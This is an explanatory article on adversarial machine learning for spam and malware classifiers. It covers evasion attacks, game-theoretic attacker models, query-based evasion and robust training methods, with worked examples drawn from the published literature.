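# Training classifiers to withstand manipulated features, and how their guarantees depend on the assumed attack

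## What does it mean to attack a classifier through its features?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories. It might sort email into spam and legitimate mail, software into malicious and harmless, or loan applicants into those likely to repay and the rest. Engineers usually build one by machine learning. They collect past cases whose correct categories they know, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until it classifies most of those cases correctly. This works as long as future cases resemble past ones, but spammers, malware authors and some borrowers have a motive to make their cases different.

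A classifier that screens emails or borrowers seldom examines them directly. Other software first converts each case into features, which are numbers that record chosen properties, and the classifier's output depends only on those numbers. Someone who can change the right numbers can therefore change the output. Robust training tries to produce classifiers that still answer correctly when this happens. Every method starts with an assumption about what the attacker can do, and the protection depends on how accurate that assumption is.

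### One email, from text to verdict

A spam filter from 2002 is simple enough to follow by hand. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word turned up in the two piles. From the counts he gave every word a probability that a message containing it is spam. "Madam" got .99, since it never occurred in his legitimate mail. "Describe" got .01, since it had not occurred in a single spam. When a new message arrives, the filter breaks the text and the headers into words, picks the fifteen whose probabilities $p_i$ lie furthest from .5, and combines them:

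$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

If $P$ exceeds .9, the filter treats the message as spam.

In one spam that Graham works through, "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each have a spam probability of .99, while "shortest", "mandatory", "sorry" and several others point the other way. The combined score is .9027, just above the filter's threshold of .9. Taking natural logarithms turns the formula into a sum, in which a word with spam probability $p_i$ adds $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. The message totals 2.23, and the threshold is 2.20. If the sender had added the word "describe" and left the rest of the sales pitch unchanged, it would have replaced the weakest of the fifteen words in the score ("valuable", at .82) and contributed −4.6, lowering the score to about .02.

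*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the vocabulary researchers use for these steps. The problem space is the set of real objects, here all possible emails. The feature map φ turns an object $z$ into a feature vector $x = φ(z)$. For Graham's filter, $x$ can be a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each word in his table, where an entry is one if the message contains that word. The feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors, and the classifier is a function on that space.

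The designer of a classifier chooses which properties φ records. For Windows programs, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists byte sequences, readable strings, the sizes of a file's sections, and the network addresses that a program contacts when analysts run it in isolation. Any choice of properties discards information. Graham's vector, for example, does not record word order, so many different messages share one vector. For software, there is usually no procedure for turning a desired vector into a working program that has it. An attacker therefore has to edit the object itself, and the edit may unintentionally change other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

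### Evasion, and how long people have studied it

Evasion means changing an input after training so that the classifier gives the verdict the attacker wants. The extra word in Graham's spam would be an example. An attacker with access to the training data can instead add doctored or mislabelled examples, so that training produces a faulty classifier. Researchers call this poisoning, and it needs different defences. Vorobeychik notes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that engineers often clean suspect data before or during training. Cleaning the data doesn't protect against evasion, though, and the usual defences against evasion assume that nobody has tampered with the training data.

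In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey, Biggio and Roli trace the field to *Adversarial Classification* (2004), in which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer. By 2007 the subject had its own workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Many papers instead date the field to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a deep neural network mislabel a picture. Biggio and Roli call this date a misconception. The spam researchers expected an opponent, whereas Szegedy's group wanted to find out what a network had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and were surprised by how small it was.

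A 2013 example from the same survey shows that a classifier's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it. Against a nonlinear version, the most aggressive strategy they could think of succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the nonlinearity itself made the detector hard to fool. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one. In the same year, Biggio's group published an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in feature space in which the score changes fastest. It defeated nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

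### The parts of an attack model

Researchers write down an attack model, which states what the attacker wants and knows, which changes the attacker can make, and how much effort or money each change takes. The categories vary slightly between authors. For example, NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

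Attackers in spam and malware detection want only one kind of error. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail and has no use for the opposite error. People who send legitimate mail have no reason to disguise it, so only the malicious inputs are manipulated. Image classification has no such natural asymmetry, so an attack model has to specify whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label or any wrong label.

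An attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the classifier (the features, the training data, the trained parameters) to little more than its verdicts on messages the attacker sends. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much such knowledge helps a spammer. They trained two common kinds of filter on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users, then simulated spammers who added innocent words to their messages. A spammer with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 or fewer words, if he chose them from the right sort of list, but random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam. A spammer who could send test messages needed to add only 30 words to get half of the blocked spam through.

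In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier, because real attackers have to learn about it by guesswork and experiment. Biggio and Roli defend the assumption as a way to test for the worst case, since it bounds the damage that a less informed attacker could do. They also doubt that anyone attacks in complete ignorance, since a person trying to fool a malware detector at least knows that it detects malware and has some idea of which edits might affect it. The two positions are compatible, because a filter has to face all spammers, and it is sensible to hold it to the standard of perfect knowledge even if most of them lack it.

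The perturbation set, written $\Delta(x)$, contains all the feature vectors that the attacker can reach from $x$. In an image, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 255. In software, an attacker can often add a feature, such as a call to a system function, but cannot remove one without breaking the program. Ling and colleagues stress that an altered malicious file must still run and do its damage for the attack to be useful.

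Costs rank the reachable changes. Lowd and Meek start from the email $x^a$ that would make the best sales pitch if no filter existed, and charge the spammer for every departure from it:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

The weight $a_i$ measures how undesirable it is for the attacker to alter feature $i$. For example, deleting the product's name has a higher weight than deleting most other words. When the attacker has a budget ε, Δ(x) becomes the set of vectors the attacker can reach within that budget, so it accounts for both the weights and the reachable changes.

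Much of the literature uses simpler measures of manipulation than these. A common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, lets the attacker change every feature by up to ε. Another, the ℓ1 norm, limits the total size of the changes. Vorobeychik remarks that security researchers have tended to use one set of norms and vision researchers another, largely out of habit, and that people in the field widely accept that such norms miss the constraints real attackers face. This limitation is serious because the rest of the mathematics takes Δ(x) as given.

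### Robust risk

Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a classifier with parameters θ on a case with features $x$ and right answer $y$, for instance 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The ordinary risk is the average over the distribution $D$ from which cases come:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker move first. In the notation used above, their robust risk replaces each input by the worst member of its perturbation set:

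$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Graham's borderline spam has an ordinary loss of 0, because its score of .9027 is above the threshold. But if Δ(x) contains every message that differs from it by one added word, one of those messages scores .02, and the loss inside the second formula is 1. A filter can therefore do very well on last month's mail and still have a very high robust risk. The two risks are equal when Δ(x) contains only $x$, and the robust risk cannot fall as the set grows.

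The second formula covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the robust risk is close to zero, then for nearly every case no change inside Δ(x) produces a wrong verdict, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. Enlarging Δ(x) covers more attacks, but making it too large rules out any useful classifier. If a spammer could turn any spam into any vector, only a filter that blocked all mail would catch every disguised spam.

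### Three assumptions

A low robust risk protects a deployed classifier only if Δ(x) contains every change that the attacker can make. For example, spam filters worked on text, so their designers worried about misspelled and added words. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began to put the whole message inside an attached image, which text filters could not process. A perturbation set that allowed only a few altered words would not have included this attack.

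The attacker also has to behave as modelled. His behaviour would not matter if training could use the exact maximum in the formula, which already takes the worst case. For a neural network, that maximum usually can't be computed exactly, so training relies on a simulated attacker who searches for bad points, and a real one may search better. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated searches from different starting points arrived at similar losses, which is encouraging, but they acknowledge that isolated worse points could exist. Models that predict the attacker's best move, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, also depend on correct assumptions about his costs and beliefs.

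The third assumption is that changing the features doesn't change the correct label. It is easy to miss because the formula expresses it only by keeping $y$ fixed while the features change from $x$ to $x'$ inside the maximum. The assumption is plainly true for a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels, but it may be false for a loan applicant, because an applicant's features can influence the correct label.

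A causal graph is a diagram of such influences, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. If somebody changes one variable by hand, the effects travel only forwards along the arrows. The first graph below is for spam and the second is for lending.

```
"madam" in the text  <---  spam or legitimate  --->  "promotion" in the text

income  --->  repayment  <---  existing debts
```

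In the first diagram, the class produces the features. A sender wants to advertise something and chooses words accordingly. Dalvi and colleagues build their model in this order, with one distribution of features for innocent messages and another for malicious ones. (The direction comes from knowing how people write spam, since the same probabilities can be factored the other way round.) Deleting "madam" from an advertisement doesn't change its class. "Madam" is a spurious feature in the technical sense because it predicts the class without influencing it. Holding $y$ fixed is correct when the manipulated features are spurious.

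In the second diagram, the features produce the outcome. Income is a causal feature, meaning that a change in it alters the true outcome. An applicant who would have defaulted might find a better-paid job and become able to repay. The formula would still compare the prediction for her new feature vector with the old answer, "will not repay", and count an approval as an error. Another applicant might submit the same numbers by forging a payslip, in which case the old answer would still be correct. Economists and computer scientists call the first kind of change improvement and the second gaming. A lender cannot tell them apart from the feature vector alone.

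## How is an attacker written into the learning problem?

Robust risk describes an attacker only through Δ(x), the set of feature vectors he can reach, and leaves out whether reaching them is worthwhile for him. Dalvi and colleagues included this in their model of spam filtering by giving each side a utility, a number for how much each outcome is worth to it. The spammer weighs what he gains from a delivered message against what he loses by disguising it, and the defender looks for a filter that does well against the disguises such a spammer would choose.

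Write $C(x)$ for the filter's verdict on a feature vector $x$, $y$ for the true class (+ for spam, − for legitimate mail), and $A(x)$ for the vector that the spammer turns $x$ into. The defender and the attacker try to maximise, respectively,

$$U_D = \mathbb{E}\Big[u_D\big(C(A(x)), y\big) - \sum_{i} V_i\Big], \qquad U_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[u_A\big(C(A(x)), y\big) - W\big(x, A(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $u_D$ and $u_A$ are the values that the defender and the attacker place on a verdict. $W(x, x')$ is the attacker's cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, summed over the individual feature changes. $V_i$ is the defender's cost of measuring feature $i$, which is close to zero for email. Senders of legitimate mail change nothing, so $A(x) = x$ whenever $y$ is −.

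Game theorists would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues thought this impractical because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They instead worked out three moves, in which the defender trains an ordinary spam filter, the spammer finds the best response to it, and the defender finds the best response to that spammer.

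### The cheapest disguise

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from separate features as if they were independent. Like Graham's filter, it comes down to a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}$$

The filter blocks a message if this sum, the log-odds of spam, exceeds a threshold set by the defender's utilities. Suppose a correct verdict has utility 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. Blocking then has the higher expected utility only if the odds of spam are better than 5.5 to 1. If a blocked legitimate message has utility −1,000 instead, the odds must be better than 500.5 to 1.

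A blocked message lies above the threshold by some amount, which Dalvi and colleagues call its gap. To get it delivered, the spammer needs changes that remove at least that much log-odds. Let $g_{i,v}$ be the log-odds he removes by changing feature $i$ to the value $v$, let $W_{i,v}$ be the cost, and let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if he makes the change and 0 if he doesn't. His cheapest disguise solves an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

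$$\min \sum_{i,v} W_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,v} g_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \ge \text{gap}(x), \quad \sum_v \delta_{i,v} \le 1 \text{ for each } i$$

This is a form of the knapsack problem, and no known method solves every large instance of it quickly. Rounding the log-odds to whole units makes it manageable, because the answer can then be built up one feature at a time, a technique known as dynamic programming. Let $M(i, w)$ be the lowest cost of removing $w$ units with only the first $i$ features:

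$$M(i,w) = \min\Big\{M(i-1,\,w),\ \min_v\big[W_{i,v} + M(i-1,\,w - g_{i,v})\big]\Big\}$$

The cost is 0 once $w$ is zero or less, and infinite if the features run out before then.

Suppose a message must lose 2.0 points of log-odds to pass, and passing is worth 2.5 to the spammer. Adding word A removes 1.2 points and adding word B removes 0.9, each at a cost of 1. Deleting a spam word removes 2.1 points but has a cost of 3, because it weakens the sales pitch. In units of 0.1, the gap is 20. Word A removes only 12 units, so $M(1, 20)$ is infinite. Adding word B removes 9 units and A covers the remaining 11, so $M(2, 20) = 2$. The deletion alone has a cost of 3, so the minimum stays at 2. The spammer therefore adds both words, for a net gain of 0.5.

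Now suppose the defender believes each added word costs the spammer 2. Adding the two words would then cost 4, so the least costly attack would be the deletion, at 3. Because that is more than the gain of 2.5, the defender wrongly predicts that the spammer will leave the message alone. Any estimate of 1.25 or more per word leads to the same prediction.

### The filter's reply

The spammer's edits alter only one of the quantities that naive Bayes uses, the probability of seeing a given vector in spam. After the edits it becomes

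$$P_A(x'\mid +) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid +)$$

The new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam that would end up as $x'$. An innocent-looking message therefore becomes more suspicious if an attacker could make a lot of spam look like it at low cost. In the example, a defender who has the attacker's costs right counts the probability of the original message toward the version with A and B added. If the defender has the costs wrong, the filter adds nothing for the original message, and the disguised version may well get through.

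Checking every possible original would take too long, so the algorithm works backwards from $x'$. A spammer who minimises costs makes no unnecessary edits, so a feature is suspect only if reversing it would push the message back over the threshold. Removing either A or B from the disguised message would do this. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if $x'$ is the lowest-cost disguise for some message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for every partly disguised version of that message, so testing one reversal at a time finds all the suspect features. The proof assumes that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps.

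Under this formula, the new filter lets the original, undisguised message through. The ordinary filter would have blocked that message, so a spammer who follows the model would have disguised it, and its probability under spam becomes zero. This helps people whose legitimate mail resembles spam, but it would also help a spammer who doesn't disguise anything.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on two email collections. The larger, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A delivered spam was worth 20 to the simulated spammer. In one scenario, he could add up to 20 words, and each word cost 1. In another, he could add up to 200 characters, and the cost was charged per character. In the third, he could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and each replacement cost 1. The table gives the errors on Ling-Spam when a blocked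 legitimate message cost the defender 10.

| Attack | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: legitimate mail blocked | New filter: spam missed | New filter: legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Added words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The new filter missed 93, about as many as the ordinary filter misses when nobody attacks it.

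These impressive numbers come from tests against exactly the spammer that the model assumes. Each side knows the other's utilities and costs, the spammer knows the trained filter in full, and nobody has tampered with the training data. The spammer also assumes that the defender hasn't allowed for him, so he attacks the ordinary filter even though the new one is in place. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes the model as the first two steps of a process in which each side keeps responding to the other. Dalvi and colleagues concede that complete information is unlikely in practice and argue that each side can usually make a rough guess, but the word costs above show that a rough guess may not be good enough.

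They also simulated a longer contest, in which the spammer retrains his model of the filter after every round. When he could add words, the contest never settled. Innocent words he used in one round became signs of spam in the next, so he dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and he went back to using them. The defender's utility alternated between two values.

### Who moves first?

Suppose the defender in the worked example has a second filter, with the threshold 0.2 lower. It blocks a few more legitimate messages, which he minds less than the missed spam. The message must now lose 2.2 points to get through. Words A and B together remove only 2.1, and every combination that removes enough costs at least 4. If the defender installs this stricter filter first and the spammer can see it, disguising the message is no longer worth the cost.

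If the two sides choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable. Once the spammer stops disguising his mail, the defender prefers the ordinary filter, which catches the undisguised spam and makes fewer mistakes. The spammer then goes back to adding words. So the defender benefits here from being able to commit to a filter. Game theorists call a game in which one side commits and the other responds a Stackelberg game.

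Two papers from the same research group work out both versions for email. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, let the two sides move simultaneously, and Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the defender commit first. In both, the defender chooses the weights $w$ of a linear classifier, which blocks a message if its score $w \cdot x$ is positive. The opponent is a single imaginary sender who stands for all senders, honest and dishonest, and can move each of the $n$ training messages from $x_i$ to $x'_i$. With equal weight on every message and a smooth measure of error called the logistic loss, their costs are

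$$J_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x'_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad J_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{\,w\cdot x'_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_i \lVert x'_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The defender pays for wrong verdicts and for large weights, which tend to fit the training messages too closely. The sender pays for high spam scores and for changing messages, and $\rho_S$ sets the price of a change. Their interests conflict over spam but coincide over legitimate mail, which both want delivered. (If the sender wanted only to maximise the defender's loss, the game would be zero-sum, and the defender would train against the worst possible change.)

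Setting the derivative of $J_S$ to zero gives the sender's best response to a known filter:

$$x'_i = x_i - \frac{\sigma(w\cdot x'_i)}{\rho_S}\,w, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The attacker moves each message in the direction opposite to the filter's weight vector $w$, and messages with higher scores move further. For example, if $w$ has length 1 and $\rho_S = 1$, a message with a score of 3 drops to about 2.11, while one with a score of −3 drops only to about −3.05. Most legitimate mail has a low score, so it barely changes, even though the model has no rule against changing it.

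The order of play determines how the defender uses this formula. In the simultaneous game, he takes the altered messages as given and chooses the best $w$ for them. In the Stackelberg game, he accounts for how the messages will move when he changes $w$. This nests one optimisation problem inside another, which is generally hard to solve. The formula simplifies the problem because it leaves only one unknown per message, the distance the message moves along $w$. Standard software can then find a solution, although it may be only a local optimum.

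The formula also requires features that can change by any amount. Li and Vorobeychik object that spam and malware classifiers often use features that are either present or absent. They use integer programming to compute Stackelberg solutions for such features directly.

### When is the equilibrium unique?

A defender who plays the simultaneous game needs to know that it has exactly one equilibrium. If there are two, the defender might prepare for one while the sender plays the other, and Brückner and colleagues note that this mismatch can be arbitrarily bad for both. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties on weights and on changes are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set.

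Uniqueness requires more. The two loss functions must have the same curvature, as the pair above does, and the penalties must be strong enough. With equal weight on every message, the second condition becomes

$$\rho_D\,\rho_S \ge 1$$

The easier it is for the sender to change messages, the more strongly the defender must restrict the size of the filter's weights to guarantee a unique equilibrium. A 2009 theorem claimed uniqueness under different conditions, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The new condition is sufficient but not necessary. In experiments that violated it by a factor of up to four, every run of the algorithm still reached the same solution. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

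A unique Nash equilibrium doesn't help the defender if the sender plays some other strategy or has already probed the filter. Brückner and Scheffer warn that playing the equilibrium may then be a bad choice for the defender. Their Stackelberg defender doesn't need a unique equilibrium and expects the sender to know the filter, but the defender must still assume that the sender minimises the costs in the model.

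### What happened on real email

Both papers use the same four collections, which hold between about 75,000 and 170,000 messages each. They come from an email provider, public mailing lists, the researchers' own mailboxes and TREC 2007, a standard test collection. In one experiment, Brückner and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression and its Nash counterpart on 400 messages at a time, half of them spam. They tested both against a passive sender, who changes nothing, and against one who plays the equilibrium strategy. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is spam. A perfect filter would score 1.

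| Collection | Passive sender: ordinary filter | Passive sender: Nash filter | Equilibrium sender: ordinary filter | Equilibrium sender: Nash filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | .957 | .924 | .912 | .925 |
| Mailing lists | .987 | .984 | .958 | .976 |
| Private mail | .961 | .944 | .903 | .912 |
| TREC 2007 | .980 | .979 | .955 | .961 |

In every collection, the Nash filter does better if the sender adapts and worse if he doesn't. On the provider's mail, it does .033 worse against a passive sender and .013 better against an adaptive one. A provider who cared only about the average score should therefore use it only if he thought the sender was more than about 70% likely to adapt. On the mailing lists, the loss is tiny and the gain is larger.

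Since nobody knows whether real spammers play an equilibrium, the group also trained filters on old mail and tested them on later mail. The Nash version of logistic regression was significantly better than the ordinary one in 59 of 80 comparisons (20 periods in each collection) and significantly worse in 5. In a separate set of 80, the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss had 57 wins and 5 losses against ordinary logistic regression, but only 16 wins and 14 losses against the Nash filter. It had 48 wins and 9 losses against a version that assumed a purely hostile sender.

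On this evidence, giving the sender realistic interests matters far more than modelling the order of play correctly. It is less clear that predicting evasion is why the filters did better. Mail also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to evasion, and a filter trained to tolerate change may handle those changes better too. The advantage was largest for small training sets and shrank as the researchers added data. Finding the Nash filter took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

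The group tried to set the penalty for a change, $\rho_S$, by checking which value worked best on more recent mail held back from training, but the scores on that mail hardly depended on the value. They concluded that $\rho_S$ is hard to estimate without labelled mail from the period in which the filter will operate, or some other knowledge of the sender, and fixed it at one value for each type of Nash filter. It plays the same role as the word costs in the earlier example, so a defender can easily get it wrong and have no data that would reveal the mistake.

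### How much can an attacker find out by asking?

The Stackelberg sender sees the filter's weights, whereas email providers keep theirs secret. Brückner and colleagues therefore call full information a pessimistic assumption. How pessimistic it is depends on what a spammer can infer from which messages the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek formalized this question. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and he can submit others to see whether they pass. He wants a passing message whose weighted sum of changes $a(x)$, introduced earlier, is close to the lowest of any message that passes. The filter counts as easy to attack if the number of queries he needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

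For linear classifiers with continuous features, the attacker can evade detection at a cost within any chosen percentage of the minimum. Both the score and the cost are sums over features, so the best attack changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. The attacker can identify that feature by estimating the relative weights from the classifier's verdicts on test messages.

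The problem is harder when features can only be present or absent. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no fast method for it is known. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek prove that whenever a passing message has more changes than that, the attacker can drop one change or replace two with one, and the message will still pass. An attacker who keeps doing this reaches the bound without learning the whole filter.

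They tested the method on two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (another linear classifier), trained on the Hotmail messages from their good-word study. With 1,000 common words to choose from, the median attack on naive Bayes changed 34 words, took 25,000 queries and had a cost about 10% above that of the best possible attack. The median attack on the maximum-entropy filter changed 12 words and took 10,000 queries. The worst attack in any setting had a cost 50% above that of the best possible one. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker found no single feature that changed the filter's classification, which were 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum-entropy runs.

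A provider might notice tens of thousands of test messages per spam. Lowd and Meek say that an attacker who knows the domain could manage with far fewer, but they leave open whether that knowledge would stay useful if the filter were retrained often. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues, 2010) extends the result from linear classifiers to every classifier for which either the blocked or the passed inputs form a convex set. Its methods also find near-optimal attacks without reconstructing the boundary between blocked and passed inputs. Li and Vorobeychik cite a more general result from 2014, that an attacker can reverse-engineer in polynomial time, to any desired precision, any classifier a defender can learn in polynomial time.

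A defender who relies on secrecy is therefore counting on the price and number of queries to stop the attacker. If a linear filter is fixed and anyone can test it for free, it is safer to assume that the spammer will learn roughly what he needs to know. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that their attacker has one unrealistic advantage. He can submit any feature vector, whereas a real attacker has to construct a message or file that produces it.

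## How is a classifier trained against the worst change to its features?

A defender who distrusts every estimate of the spammer's costs can train without one. He chooses a perturbation set Δ(x) and prepares for the worst vector in it, however unlikely the spammer is to pick that one. With $n$ training examples, he has to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \max_{x'\in\Delta(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

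This is the robust risk from earlier, averaged over the training examples. The attacker chooses the feature vector that maximizes the loss, and the defender chooses θ to minimize that maximum. Solving both problems together is hard because the worst vector can change every time training adjusts θ. For linear classifiers and simple perturbation sets, the maximum can be worked out algebraically, which leaves an ordinary training problem. Neural networks need the simulated attacks mentioned earlier.

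### A linear classifier in an ε box

A linear classifier computes the score $w\cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a fixed offset. As before, let $y$ be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The margin, $y(w\cdot x+b)$, is positive when the classification is correct, and the larger it is, the more an attacker has to change. Support vector machines (SVMs), a common kind of classifier, use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\text{margin})$, which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

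Suppose the attacker can change every feature by up to ε in either direction. A change $\delta_j$ to feature $j$ alters the margin by $y\,w_j\delta_j$. Each feature has its own limit, so he can push every one of these terms down to its lowest value, $-\varepsilon|w_j|$, by moving the feature against its weight. The lowest margin he can reach is

$$\min_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$$

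If the weights are 3, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the attack removes 0.45 from the margin. A spam message with a margin of 0.4 therefore gets through, but one with a margin of 0.5 is still caught.

The hinge loss never falls when the margin falls, so the attack that minimises the margin also maximises the loss. Substituting it into the min-max problem gives

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\Big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+b) + \varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|\Big)$$

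Training no longer requires a search for attacks, and the problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that the worst shift doesn't depend on $x$. It moves every message in a class by the same amount in the same direction. If only spammers alter their mail, the extra term belongs only in the loss for spam.

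The penalty depends on how the attacker is limited, so the same training data can produce very different classifiers. If the attacker can make changes of total size ε, the worst attack puts the whole change on the feature with the largest weight, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon\max_j|w_j|$. Training against this attack keeps the largest weight small and spreads the evidence over many features, whereas training against the box, where each feature has its own limit, keeps the sum of the absolute weights small and tends to remove weak features altogether.

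### Regularisation as robustness

Engineers were penalising large weights, a practice known as regularisation, long before they worried about attackers. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that for SVMs this is exactly equivalent to training against a certain attacker. He can move the $n$ training examples in any direction, as long as the distances add up to no more than $c$:

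$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le c}\ \sum_i \max\big(0, 1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big) \;=\; \min_{w,b}\ \Big\{c\lVert w\rVert + \sum_i\max\big(0,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)\Big\}$$

Moving example $i$ by $\delta_i$ raises its hinge loss by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert$, so the whole budget adds at most $c\lVert w\rVert$. The attacker can reach that limit if no linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly, because at least one example then lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Hinge loss there grows in proportion to the distance moved, so the attacker can use the entire budget on that example. If the data are separable, as they always are for some popular nonlinear SVMs, the penalty $c\lVert w\rVert$ is only an upper bound on the added loss.

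This attacker is much weaker than a spammer, because his budget covers the whole training set. With $c = 10$ and 1,000 messages, he can move one message by 10 or every message by 0.01. If he could move every message by 10, the total would be a thousand times larger. Xu and colleagues call perturbation sets of that kind overly conservative. Their criticism is reasonable for random noise, which rarely pushes every example in the most harmful direction at once, but spammers push every message in the direction that helps them.

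The theorem therefore does not show that a regularised spam filter is already safe from evasion. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) tested an SVM with a penalty on its largest weight, the penalty that matches a limit on the total size of the changes. Their integer-programming method did significantly better than this SVM against spammers with a limited budget.

The equivalence also gives some guidance on choosing the regularisation penalty. The usual penalty treats all directions of change alike. If some features vary more than others, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and choosing the penalty to fit the differences between the halves.

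### Deleting the most useful features

A spammer can remove a telltale word altogether, which a small ε doesn't describe well. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers to tolerate the deletion of any $K$ features (setting them to zero). They also had innocent causes in mind, such as dead camera pixels or a word like "hurricane" that marks spam for one season and then disappears.

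Feature $j$ contributes $y\,w_jx_j$ to the margin. The most harmful deletion removes the $K$ largest contributions, so the worst hinge loss on example $i$ is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+b) + s_i\big), \qquad s_i = \text{the sum of the } K \text{ largest } y_i w_j x_{ij}$$

This example shows what the loss rewards. A spam message contains four words that the filters look for, each recorded as a 1, and the offset $b$ is −2.5. Each row of the table gives one filter's scores after the most harmful deletions.

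| Weights | Nothing deleted | One word deleted | Two words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 3.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

All three filters give the intact message the same score, with zero hinge loss. With $K = 1$, the worst-case loss is 0.5 for the weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and 2.5 for (5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which rely almost entirely on one word. The guarantee for (3, 1, 1, 1) holds only for $K = 1$, because a second deletion gets the message past the filter. With equal weights, the filter still catches the message after two deletions, but real words are rarely equally informative, and making their weights more equal can cause mistakes on other mail. None of these guarantees covers added words, such as "describe", which would have got Graham's spam past his filter.

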